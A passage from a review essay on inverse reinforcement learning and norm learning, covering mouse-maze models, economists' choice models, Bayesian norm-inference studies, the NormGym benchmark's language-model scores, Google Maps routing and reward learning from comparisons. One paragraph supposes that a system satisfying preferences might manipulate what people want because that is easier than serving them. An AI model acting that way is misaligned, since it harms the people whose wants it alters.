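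Because this demonstrator was artificial, Sheng and colleagues could also compare the inferred objectives with the true ones. In their table, PRISM had the smallest error after the demonstrator gave up, at 5.60, against 6.12 for the Markov chain and 6.74 for a method with a single reward. While the demonstrator was heading for its goal, however, the single-reward method had an error of 2.06 and PRISM 2.40, so the model that predicted best did not always recover the objective best. They write that PRISM had the smallest error for both goals, which contradicts the table.

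On the mouse maze, PRISM scored −0.65 and SWIRL, with two locations, scored −0.73. Both used three goals and the same 238 trajectories. These scores correspond to probabilities of 52% and 48% for each choice the mouse made. Over a trajectory of 500 steps, this difference makes the mouse's actual path about 10¹⁷ times as likely under PRISM.

This comparison may favour PRISM, however. At each step, PRISM's network receives the mouse's location and the action it takes there. The model then uses the network's output to weight the policies that predict that same action. For example, if one policy always turns left at a junction and another always turns right, a network that receives a left turn as input can put all its weight on the first policy. The model will then give the left turn a probability of 1 without having predicted anything. If Sheng and colleagues calculated the test score from these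 weights, some of PRISM's lead may come from receiving the action it was meant to predict. SWIRL's score does not have this problem, because SWIRL estimates the current goal from earlier steps before it scores each action. Giving PRISM's network only the earlier actions would make the comparison fair.

The score is also little help in deciding how many goals a demonstrator has. On the maze, PRISM scored −0.87 with one goal, −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control, after sorting the camera images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. With four goals, the model split the recordings into phases that a person would recognise: approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. The score kept rising up to six goals, the most they tried, but with five or more the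 phases became too short to interpret. They chose four for this reason, although six predicted better.

### Were the rewards needed?

On the maze, neither Ke and colleagues nor Sheng and colleagues ran a model with the same memory and switching but no rewards, so better prediction does not show that inferring rewards helped.

In fact, the rewards in PRISM cannot improve what it is able to predict. PRISM has a separate reward for every action in every location, and a table that large can reproduce any memoryless policy. Rawat and Rust give a simple recipe, which is to set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. Suppose a mouse at some junction goes left 50% of the time, right 30% and back 20%. The rewards are then −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. If the rewards everywhere follow this recipe, the value of being at any junction is ln(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0 or its equivalent, so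 future rewards cancel out and the Boltzmann formula gives back 50%, 30% and 20%. (PRISM calculates future value slightly differently, so it needs slightly different rewards, but they exist for any policy.)

A program that stored three tables of action frequencies and used PRISM's network to switch between them could therefore make exactly the same predictions without any rewards. The same is true of SWIRL with two locations, since it has a separate reward for every move. A model with a more restricted reward would be a better test. If it allowed only one rewarding place per goal and still predicted as well as the frequency tables, that would be evidence that the mice were pursuing those places.

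Ke and colleagues did compare SWIRL with models without rewards, but on different data. They used 159 recordings of mice in an empty arena, with behaviour described as a sequence of "syllables" such as pausing, walking and grooming. The state is the current syllable and the action is the next one. All four versions of SWIRL predicted better than two switching models that learn only which syllable tends to follow which. Ke and colleagues conclude that learning rewards is beneficial. But here too SWIRL has a reward for every pair of syllables, so both kinds of model can represent the same predictions. The difference must come from how the programs fit the data, which could be a practical advantage of IRL but does not show that the mice had those rewards.

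The history-dependent reward did worse than the simpler one in the arena. Ke and colleagues suggest this was because they had merged repeated syllables, so one step could last much longer than another. IRL with a single reward scored −2.206, slightly worse than the −2.197 that would result from assigning equal probability to each of the nine syllables.

The arena study also had evidence besides prediction, because the original experimenters had measured dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The rewards for two of the five inferred goals had correlations of 0.40 and 0.48 with dopamine levels, and those for the other three had correlations between 0.04 and 0.27. This support is modest, but researchers with only a table of frequencies would have had no reason to look for it.

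In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) first learn the mice's policies in the maze by imitation, then calculate rewards from those policies. Since nobody knows the mice's true rewards, they check these rewards against others inferred from the same trajectories, which they treat as the truth. The two sets of rewards agree on the main features, but they could both be wrong in the same way.

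*Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* calls models without rewards descriptive, because they do not explain why an animal's actions follow one another as they do. If somebody moved the water port, a frequency table would still predict that the mice go to the old location. A learner that had inferred a reward for water, and knew the new layout, could predict the new route, but one that had inferred a reward for a particular dead end would make the same mistake as the table. Testing on held-out trajectories from an unchanged maze cannot show which of these models could predict the new route.

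In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied IRL to mice catching crickets and to mice learning a labyrinth with cues. They then had the fitted models generate long stretches of behaviour, a harder test than predicting one action at a time, and the models reproduced key features of the animals' performance. Their method also allows rewards to change gradually with experience, which brings back the problem of the film viewer who is still discovering their tastes. If a mouse goes to the water more directly each day, it may want water more, or it may know the way better.

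### How economists handle the past

Economists began fitting models of this kind to people in the 1980s, more than a decade before IRL. In their models, called dynamic discrete choice models, a person repeatedly picks from a short list of actions and looks ahead to the consequences. The reward for action a in state s is r(s, a) + ε(a). The analyst can see s, but only the person knows the ε terms, which represent things like back pain on the day of a long drive. If the person always takes the best action and the ε terms follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like with a longer upper tail, the choice probabilities have the Boltzmann form.

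Economists' models represent past choices in the state. A household's last car purchase, for example, is represented by the type and age of the car it now owns, and a worker's past jobs by years of experience. This is state augmentation, and the analyst has to decide what to include, as the critics of IRL complained. Economists are often better placed to decide than the designer of a care robot, because an old car costs more to run whatever its owner's values are.

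It is harder to distinguish the effect of past choices from lasting differences between people. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive on any given day and half take the bus, and 82% of those who drove yesterday drive again today. This could happen because everyone is alike and tends to repeat yesterday's choice. It could also happen if yesterday's choice has no effect, but half the commuters like driving and do it 90% of the time while the others do it 10% of the time.

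Following the same people for a third day separates these two explanations. Among commuters who took the bus on the first day and drove on the second, 82% drive on the third if habit depends only on the previous day. If commuters instead differ in taste, only 50% drive, because the mixed record is equally likely in both groups. The test is less clear if habits build up over several days, because the first day's choice could then affect the third day's through habit as well.

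An outside event can give stronger evidence. If a road closure forces everyone onto the bus for a day, only 18% of people drive the next day in the town of habits, compared with 50% in the town of fixed tastes. The difference matters for policy because a free one-month bus pass could have lasting effects in the first town but not in the second.

When no such event occurs, economists often assume there are a few hidden types of people, each with its own preferences, and estimate the size of each group together with the effect of past choices. The simplest dynamic discrete choice models leave out such lasting differences by assuming that the ε terms are drawn afresh each period. Someone who always dislikes buses breaks this assumption, and economists may mistake the constant dislike for an effect of earlier choices. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and say economists make it to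 keep the computation manageable. Other methods, including Bayesian ones that simulate the missing information, allow the hidden terms to persist, but some are slow.

The maze studies face the same difficulty. Ten mice produced 238 trajectories, and each model fits one set of rewards to all of them. If some mice explore more than others, a network with memory can improve its predictions by estimating from a mouse's earlier moves how much it explores, which would look like memory in the mouse. Holding out whole mice instead of separate trajectories would show whether a model's predictions carry over to new animals. Fitting separate rewards for each mouse would help separate differences between mice from the effects of history.

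### Forecasting a tax that nobody has paid

IRL can predict people's everyday choices quite well. Rawat and Rust mention a 2008 study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers in which it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a held-out sample. To predict behaviour under familiar conditions, though, economists usually use "reduced-form" models, which summarise behaviour without explaining it and which Rawat and Rust liken to behavioural cloning. If a tax has changed often enough in the past, a reduced-form model can also forecast the effect of changing it again. Economists infer preferences when a policy has no close precedent, or when they want to know whether it would make people better off.

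The Danish car-tax study, published in 2022, had both aims. Denmark's very high tax on new cars had barely changed, so the researchers modelled how households buy, keep and trade cars, and inferred their preferences from choices made under the existing tax. They then simulated other tax rates, letting used-car prices adjust to each one, since cheaper new cars change what people will pay for used ones. They found that Denmark could cut the tax on new cars and raise the tax on fuel in a way that would benefit most citizens, bring in more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

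This kind of forecast is affected less than most by the problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A tax adds a known sum to the cost of certain choices. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping remain equivalent when that sum is added to each, so they all lead to the same forecast, provided that cars age and break down as before. The researchers still need to learn from price differences in the data how much a given sum matters to a household. Forecasts are less reliable when a policy changes the consequences of a choice, as a new railway line would, because rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well can then lead to different predictions.

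The Danish results are simulations, and the study did not test them against an actual reform. Field experiments provide a better test. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, from 2006 and 2026, in which researchers fitted a model only to the control group, whose circumstances had not changed. In both, the model accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. This is much stronger evidence for inferred preferences than predicting held-out choices from the same setting, because a table of the control group's past choices has no entry for the new treatment.

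Even a successful forecast depends on assumptions about what people believe. Most of these models assume that people know the true probabilities of the outcomes of their choices. Professional tennis is an unusually good place to test this assumption, because economists can be fairly sure that the server wants to win. In a 2025 study that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers took that goal as given and inferred the servers' beliefs from where they aimed. The researchers concluded that players served less well than they could have because they misjudged their chances of winning with different serves. If the researchers had assumed correct beliefs and inferred the reward instead, they would have attributed the same serves to a preference for one side of the court.

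## Experiments on learning norms from groups

IRL usually infers what one demonstrator wants, or assumes that everyone in a group wants the same things. A social norm applies to people who want different things, so an observer can learn about it from all of them at once. Their differences even help, because when people with different desires all do the same thing, something other than desire probably explains it.

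### Five returned trays

Suppose a visitor to a canteen sees five strangers carry their trays to a rack at the far end. The visitor assumes that one person in five likes returning trays. Without a norm, people who like it return their trays 90% of the time and everyone else does so 10% of the time, so the probability that a stranger returns a tray is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. With a norm, those rates rise to 95% and 80%, and the probability becomes 0.83. If the visitor initially thinks a norm is 10% likely, seeing the first tray returned raises that estimate to 26%, and seeing the fifth raises it to 97%.

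Applying IRL to each stranger separately would lead the visitor to infer that five people happen to like returning trays. That fits what they did but gives no reason to expect the same of a sixth person. If the visitor infers the norm instead, they should expect the sixth person to return the tray about 81% of the time.

But perhaps people in this town just like returning trays. If four in five do, a stranger returns a tray with probability 0.74 even without a norm, and five returned trays are only 1.8 times as likely with the norm as with the shared taste. Seeing more people return their trays separates the two explanations very slowly.

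Observing people who clearly dislike returning trays distinguishes a norm from a shared taste much faster. Suppose three of the five people grumble about the walk but return their trays anyway. Someone who dislikes returning trays does it 80% of the time with a norm and 10% of the time without one, whatever their neighbours like. Each grumbler's returned tray therefore favours the norm by 8 to 1, and all three together favour it by 8³, or 512 to 1. A reproach from an onlooker would also favour the norm, since people seldom scold strangers for having different tastes.

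### How people judge norms

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) tested whether people reason this way by showing 200 American participants two short illustrated stories. In the first, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table, unaware that Casey is watching. Casey can either say nothing or ask Bailey to return it. In the second, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street while Darcy watches.

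For each story, four groups of participants supplied the numbers for a Bayesian model. They judged how likely the norm was, what the characters probably wanted, and how the characters would act given the norm, the desire or both. Tan and Ong then calculated what an observer should conclude from each action and, without adjusting the model to fit, compared this with the direct judgements of a fifth group of about 50 people.

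They compared several versions of the model, and the table gives the correlation between each version's conclusions and people's judgements.

| What influences actions in the model | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Norms and desires, and norms also shape desires | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms and desires, independently | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desires only, but norms shape desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only, with no norms | 0.944 | 0.772 |
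| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

As the models predicted, people thought the norm less likely after Bailey left the tray, and more likely again if Casey objected. Results from the littering story also support the first model over one without norms, but in the tray story the model without norms did just as well. Two other models did even better there, although participants' answers about desires and actions contradicted those models' assumptions. Tan and Ong call the tray results hard to interpret and suggest that people differ in how they think about norms.

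The correlations are based on only a few average judgements per story. The study is decent evidence that people distinguish norms from desires, at least for littering. It does not test whether they can discover an unstated norm by watching a crowd, because each story has one possible offender and one onlooker, and the questions named the norm.

### Agents that assume everyone shares the rules

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a learner that has to identify a group's norms from a list of 68 candidates. Four simulated agents collect apples beside a river, and the apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow five norms. One norm forbids taking apples on another agent's land, and a second requires cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty. The fourth agent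 is the learner, which initially gives each candidate norm a low probability and watches the others for 300 steps.

The learner assumes that the others pursue their own rewards, know the norms and plan to comply with them. After each action a in state s, it updates its belief in each candidate norm ν separately:

new P(ν) ∝ P(a | s, ν) × old P(ν), with P(a | s, ν) ∝ exp(Q^ν(s, a)).

Here Q^ν is the value of the action if ν is the only norm in force, including the penalty for breaking it. This is IRL's Boltzmann formula with α = 1. Suppose taking an apple from a neighbour's land is worth 1 without the norm and −1 with it, and walking past is worth 0. An agent then walks past 27% of the time without the norm and 73% of the time with it, so each observation of an agent walking past multiplies the odds of the norm by 2.7. Six such observations raise the belief that the norm is in force from 5%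 to 95%.

The method refines IRL, because each agent's hidden objective is now its own reward minus a penalty for breaking rules that everyone shares.

After 300 steps, the learner had identified 83% of the real norms with at least 95% confidence, averaged over 13 runs. But only 32% of the norms it identified at that confidence were real, or roughly four real norms and nine spurious ones.

Some of the spurious norms overlapped with others, since a river that is more than 40% dirty is also more than 30% dirty. A learner that compared whole sets of norms could detect when one norm makes another unnecessary, but 68 candidates form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets. Other spurious norms came from coincidences. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so nobody moved while it was more than 55% dirty, and the learner inferred that moving was forbidden then.

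The learner also mostly missed a real norm, that farmers should pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them. The learner's confidence in the norm reached only 0.4, apparently because it treated the difficulty of complying as evidence against the norm. This is probably fixable, since the causal model of Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia could recognise an attempt that failed through bad luck.

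In a further experiment, old agents died and new ones that didn't know the norms replaced them. A norm against taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when agents lived for 600. The obligations applied to particular roles, so a newcomer had only one other agent to learn from. Agents unsure of an obligation also often gave up halfway through fulfilling it, which made it even harder to observe. Three agents that started without any norms came to agree on some by watching one another, though many of these norms served no purpose.

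Oldenburg and Tan contrast their 300 steps with the millions that earlier programs needed to learn norms through trial, error and punishment. They took the figure for the earlier programs from previous papers and did not run those programs in their own world. Their learner also had a list containing the right norms and a fairly accurate model of the world and the other agents, which probably explains much of the difference. Groups that followed all five norms collected more reward and lost far fewer apple fields than groups without them. But the main experiments include no IRL learner that infers a separate reward for each agent, so the results do not show how much the assumption of shared norms contributed.

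### Language models in an unfamiliar café

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can work out a norm without a list of candidates, as a newcomer to a real community has to. The model controls a newcomer in a café laid out on a grid, with six to ten agents in total. The other agents follow a hidden norm, except for one that does not know it. Whenever any agent breaks the norm, a red X appears on that agent for one step.

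The 50 norms are arbitrary so that a model cannot rely on manners it has already learned. Some restrict where agents may go, for example by forbidding them to leave through the bottom door. Others govern how agents move, set the shape of a queue, or assign doors or seats by shirt colour. Several depend on the past. For example, one allows agents to sit only if they have already visited a marked zone.

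For 200 steps, the model chooses moves and writes down its current estimate of the norm. Li and colleagues then freeze that estimate and run three tests in the café and three in another building, such as a library. In every test, the shortest route breaks the norm. To pass, the model must reach both its goals without breaking the norm. The table gives the percentage of tests passed, and its scores for the four kinds of norm come from the café tests.

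| | Where to go | How to move | Queues | Sharing | All, café | All, new building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human for each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

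Four smaller models passed at most 4% of the tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a million steps of practice for each norm, passed 8% or 13% in the café, depending on the network. To check that the tasks were solvable, Li and colleagues gave each of 50 people two norms from a set of 25. The human figure uses the best result for each norm, from about four people, rather than the average.

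GPT-5.6 Sol passed about twice as many tests when it knew the norm, so most of its failures came from not having worked out the norm. The models' stated beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw agents comply. Most human participants reported learning either from watching others or equally from watching and from their own mistakes.

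In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed from step 40 to step 96 that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. During that time, other agents made 173 such moves, and none drew a red X. Even if only one violation in ten drew a red X, the chance of seeing none in 173 would be about one in 80 million. A Bayesian learner would have dropped the belief much earlier, but the model dropped it only when it received a red X itself.

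The models also added norms that did not exist, as Oldenburg and Tan's learner had. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Li and colleagues used as the judge, classed 43% of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs as spurious and another 29% as merely restating the instructions. In one case, Opus correctly described a bent queue but then added an exit route and some no-go areas. As in the benchmarks for constraint learning, the pass rate does not reflect unnecessary restrictions unless they keep the newcomer from its goals.

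Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol was only copying the other agents. They took eight norms on which it had passed every test and gave all the other agents an extra habit that never drew a sanction. Depending on the norm, the agents either all left by the same door or paused after every step. The model still passed every test for six of the norms. It did worse on the two that forbade leaving by a particular door, where the habit was pausing. When the bottom door was forbidden, it inferred rules about queueing and giving way from the pauses, and missed the rule about the door.

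According to the paper's main text, the model never identified the extra habit as the norm. That is compatible with the failure at the bottom door, where the model invented a different norm to explain why agents paused, rather than concluding that they must pause. The six successes are good evidence against simple copying. The two failures are harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues chose norms with perfect scores, and some of those scores would probably have dropped on a second attempt anyway. *Reading the Room* (2026) nevertheless reports a similar weakness, a marked tendency in language models to copy behaviour that no norm requires.

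Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions raised its pass rate from 0% to 13.7%, but it still barely revised its beliefs after watching them.

*NormGym* has no Bayesian learner for comparison. A Bayesian learner given the list of 50 norms would probably do very well, because every unpunished move rules out the norms that forbid it. Thinking of the right norm may be harder, and a language model could help with that. Oldenburg and Tan suggest using language models to supply the initial probabilities of different norms. The learner could then use Bayes' rule to update those probabilities with the kind of evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol ignored.

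### One reward for each person or value

Other researchers keep rewards and represent disagreement by learning several of them. In the method of Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, a program first uses IRL to learn a separate reward from each demonstrator. It then shows somebody pairs of its own attempts and asks which is better. If r(τ) lists the rewards that attempt τ earns and w lists the weights on them, the chance that the person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

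exp(w · r(τ₁)) / [exp(w · r(τ₁)) + exp(w · r(τ₂))].

This is the Boltzmann formula again, applied to two options. Each answer makes some weights more likely, and the program picks pairs for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights.

In one test, a simulated robot had to rescue six people and fight a fire. Peschl and colleagues gave their program 50 demonstrations of rescues and a ready-made reward for fighting the fire. After 25 comparisons, it saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40 for fighting the fire. A program that learned from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people and scored 12, even after 1,000 comparisons. The result is better evidence of how much the demonstrations and ready-made reward helped than of how best to combine people's values.

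In a second test, more relevant to norms, one simulated demonstrator helped people and another cleaned floors, but both avoided breaking vases. When comparing pairs of the robot's attempts, Peschl and colleagues always chose the one that broke more vases, yet the robot still learned to break fewer. The method combines the rewards inferred from the two demonstrators without negative weights, so if both rewards penalise broken vases, any mixture does too. The robot therefore learned a shared norm, although nobody had represented it explicitly.

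The same feature would preserve a bad habit that both demonstrators had, no matter how many people objected to it. The program also cannot tell a norm about vases from a shared liking for them. This doesn't affect the robot's behaviour in that room, but it would if the robot moved to a place with other norms or had to decide whether to stop somebody else from breaking a vase. All the demonstrators and answers were simulated. When one answer in ten was random, the learned trade-offs were much less accurate.

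*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns a reward for each value instead of each person. The program learns what a value means in practice from comparisons that state how much better one course of action serves it than another. IRL then finds how much weight each agent gives to each value. In a simulated fire, the values were professionalism and saving as many lives as possible. The program recovered the weights almost exactly, returning 0.201 and 0.800 for an agent whose true weights were 0.2 and 0.8. The task was easier than it would be with people, because the program could use the agents' exact policies instead of a limited record of their actions.

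It did less well with simulated drivers on a map of Shanghai. It reproduced their routes perfectly but sometimes got their values wrong. One driver gave no weight to saving fuel, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to saving time. The program's estimates were 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also saved fuel on this map, so the two values usually favoured the same route.

Such an error would become visible if fuel and time no longer varied together. Suppose two new routes are equally comfortable, but one takes 1 unit of time and 2 of fuel, while the other takes 1.2 of each. The driver would take the faster route, which has a weighted cost of 0.67 against 0.80. Under the learned weights, the slower route has the lower cost, 0.71 against 0.74, so a programme meant to respect this driver's values would choose the wrong route.

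Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also respond to those who want norms represented explicitly by putting the effects of norms into the model of the world, where breaking a norm sometimes leads to punishment. An agent that dislikes punishment will usually comply, so its reward does not need to include the norm. This works for drivers who obey a speed limit to avoid fines, but it does not explain why someone returns a tray in an empty canteen. It also requires an observer to know the norms and their penalties in advance, but a newcomer has to learn them.

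Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that people agree on what each value means and disagree only about how important it is. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this approach to whole societies by sorting agents into groups with similar values. Somebody must still decide how much each group counts. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that technical methods cannot settle which values a machine ought to have.

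### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (the lead author is the Tan of the two Bayesian studies) argue that no choice of weights would be right, because preferences are the wrong target for an AI system that acts across many parts of life. People's preferences change, sometimes only because people have adapted to oppression or addiction. A system that tries to satisfy present preferences may entrench the damage, or may change what people want if that is easier than providing it. The preferences people state are also usually answers to narrow questions, such as how well a reply follows instructions, and are a poor guide to what is good for them overall.

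Adding up preferences brings further problems. Suppose a clinic's robot receptionist has five patients with colds and one with chest pain. Each patient with a cold would gain 1 from going ahead of the patient with chest pain, who would gain 4 from going first. The total favours the patients with colds by 5 to 4, although any decent receptionist would put the urgent case first. A defender of preferences could object that chest pain matters far more than these figures suggest, but if the patients reported them sincerely, that objection corrects their preferences by some other standard. If the reports were insincere, the patients had found that exaggerating could get them seen sooner.

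Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the robot follow the norms for a good receptionist that the people affected would agree on. They accept that learned rewards suit narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily make trade-offs. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) takes a similar view. It starts from how people can live together and concludes that asking what is appropriate is more useful for governing AI than asking whether a system matches somebody's intent. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define.

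The best reply is that norms have the same faults as preferences. *Follow the Norm* (2026) points out that someone who rigidly follows a norm of honesty may do harm by revealing private information, while someone who breaks a norm of loyalty to report fraud may do good. Norms also change, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that AI systems may help to change them, for instance by getting people used to machines that act on their own. A system that follows norms could therefore change the norms it is meant to follow, just as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fear that a system that satisfies preferences could change those preferences.

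They can answer that they mean norms people would agree to, which may differ from the norms people follow now. This deals with bad norms, but the norms people would agree to are much harder to observe. Watching a community reveals which norms it enforces, including pointless and unjust ones, and both Oldenburg and Tan's learner and the models in *NormGym* learn norms of that kind. To find out what people would agree to, someone has to ask what they want and what they would accept in exchange. Preferences are therefore still needed as evidence about which norms to adopt, even if satisfying them is no longer the machine's objective.

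Most of this dispute concerns what a machine should aim at, which is separate from how it should learn. A machine that aims to follow norms could still learn them with IRL's reasoning, as in Oldenburg and Tan's work. Even someone who rejects the case for norms would want a care robot to know that residents expect it to ask before changing the television channel, and the robot would learn more about this by watching the whole common room than by inferring one resident's reward.

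## Evidence from systems in use

Google applied IRL to route finding in Google Maps. Companies that build language models mostly ask people to compare answers to learn their preferences, although researchers have recently begun to train such models with IRL too.

### Routes in Google Maps

Drivers trade travel time against tolls, hills, road surfaces and much else, and nobody has a complete list of these trade-offs. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, inferred these trade-offs from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still called this work the largest published real-world use of IRL.

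Each state is a road segment and each action is a turn onto the next one. Whether a turn is a U-turn depends on which road the driver came from. The state records that road, not just the junction, so a Markovian reward can penalise U-turns.

The main measure is the share of real trips that exactly match the suggested route. Barnes and colleagues compared their method with the fastest route, both with and without hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the share of matching car trips rose from 42.8% with the hand-tuned penalties to 49.6% with IRL. This gain of about seven percentage points is a relative improvement of 16%, the lower end of their reported range of 16 to 24%. The 24% is for two-wheelers such as scooters, for which they had data from only part of the world.

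They tested different kinds of reward in nine urban areas, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham. The table gives the share of exact matches.

| How the system chooses a route | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| IRL, weighted sum of road features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| IRL, neural network on road features | 46.3% | 50.0% |
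| IRL, separate reward for each road segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| IRL, network plus separate rewards | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Much of the gain comes from giving each road segment its own reward, but these rewards don't always reflect preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the road anyway, because the gate is almost never closed, and the program gave that segment a large positive reward. This reward compensated for the map's error, and drivers presumably had no special liking for the road. The reward improves the route, but if someone began locking the gate, Google Maps would keep sending drivers there until Google retrained the model or corrected the map. A reward specific to one segment also provides no information about new roads.

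The choice of behaviour model made less difference. With the most detailed reward, a method that assumes drivers take the best route matched 46.8% of car trips, and one that allows for mistakes by treating drivers as Boltzmann-rational matched 49.9%. A more refined account of how people plan added very little on this task. The best method, which assumes that drivers weigh up many possible paths for the next ten segments or so and only the best path after that, matched 50.3%, which was 0.23 percentage points more than the next-best method (p = 0.051).

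An exact match shows only that the system predicted a trip, not that the driver was better off. The trips came from people who had navigation switched on, so many of them were probably following a route that Google Maps had suggested. This would raise the old system's score, which makes the improvement more impressive, but it would also teach the new system some of the old system's choices as if they were the drivers' own. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their data will lead the system to learn some rewards that do not reflect what people want. In a blog post about the work, *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, Barnes (2023) also mentions benefits in live experiments with users but gives no figures.

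### Planning for 200 million road segments

IRL has been used on the Google Maps road network, which has about 200 million states, although Scheutz and Little judged it infeasible for all but very simple tasks. IRL takes a lot of computation at this size because the program must recompute how drivers would behave after every change to the reward.

Barnes and colleagues split the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. They merged segments that have only one exit into the next segment, and split junctions with many exits into several smaller ones. Together, these two changes made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on the routes. They also started each calculation from the best path to the destination, which a standard search algorithm finds quickly. With detailed planning limited to ten segments, training was 70% faster than with a standard maximum entropy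 method that considers every path all the way to the destination. Training the final model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, with the work spread over many machines.

Google's researchers did not test behavioural cloning, but they give reasons for avoiding it. The correct turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a table of turns would need a separate entry for every destination. A table with 360 million entries would grow to about 7 × 10¹⁶. The reward for each road segment stays the same wherever the driver is going, so Google can calculate all the rewards in advance, store them, and use an ordinary search algorithm to find a route when somebody asks for one.

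Cloning's errors can also compound on long trips. If a cloned driver takes a wrong turn, it may reach roads that no demonstration to that destination covered, and make further mistakes there. Longer trips offer more chances to go wrong and more time to stay lost, so the total loss can grow with the square of the trip's length. The average car trip in the data has about 100 segments.

These are good reasons, but a neural network that takes the destination as an input would not need 7 × 10¹⁶ entries. Without a test, the size of IRL's advantage over a well-built cloning system is unknown. It is safer to conclude that a reward is convenient to store when the goal changes with every request and the map stays the same.

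### Why language models learn from comparisons

Developers first train a language model to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, they usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, a form of behavioural cloning in which the model learns to reproduce good answers to sample prompts. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns a reward function from their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to give answers that score highly on it.

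*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argued for learning rewards from this kind of feedback before language-model assistants were widely used. The paper treated IRL as one way to learn a reward, with behaviour as the feedback, and criticised it on two grounds. First, behaviour does not identify the reward, since a reward of zero is consistent with any behaviour. Second, IRL assumes that people act directly on what they want, even when that is an inefficient way to communicate it. For example, telling a robot that you want coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making coffee at that time for several days while it watches.

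They also expected many tasks to be easier to judge than to do. Most readers can tell which of two short stories is better, though few could write either. Someone who gives demonstrations has to be good at the task, and a program that only imitates that person will struggle to do better.

The two complaints do not support comparisons equally. The one about coffee is an argument for telling the robot what to do, which would also be faster than judging one breakfast after another. Leike and colleagues discuss another remedy, cooperative IRL, in which the person knows that the robot is learning and chooses informative actions. They object that its formal version assumes people can observe their own reward function, in which case they could write it down.

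The complaint about identification applies to comparisons too. The usual model of how people compare answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which Peschl and colleagues also used for pairs of their program's attempts. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

An answer worth 2 should beat an answer worth 1 about 73% of the time. The same formula, with α = 1, describes a Boltzmann-rational writer giving a demonstration, except that its denominator sums over every possible answer. Comparisons therefore leave the reward's scale and zero point as uncertain as demonstrations do, and learning from comparisons refines IRL by changing its data.

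The change makes the sum much easier to calculate, because the sum for a comparison has only two terms. The sum for a demonstration includes every possible answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible answers that are ten tokens long, so nobody can calculate the sum for a demonstration directly.

Comparisons also show how people rank mediocre answers, which a perfect demonstration does not. For example, a developer whose model gives some rude answers and some dull ones can ask someone to choose between them.

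### The whole conversation is the state

In the standard formal model of text generation, the state is the prompt plus every token so far, and the action is the next token. So if a user asks an assistant not to mention an illness and later says it is fine to mention it, the current state contains both statements, and a Markovian reward can depend on which came last. The critics' argument that such rewards cannot represent the past therefore does not apply to anything that happened within the conversation.

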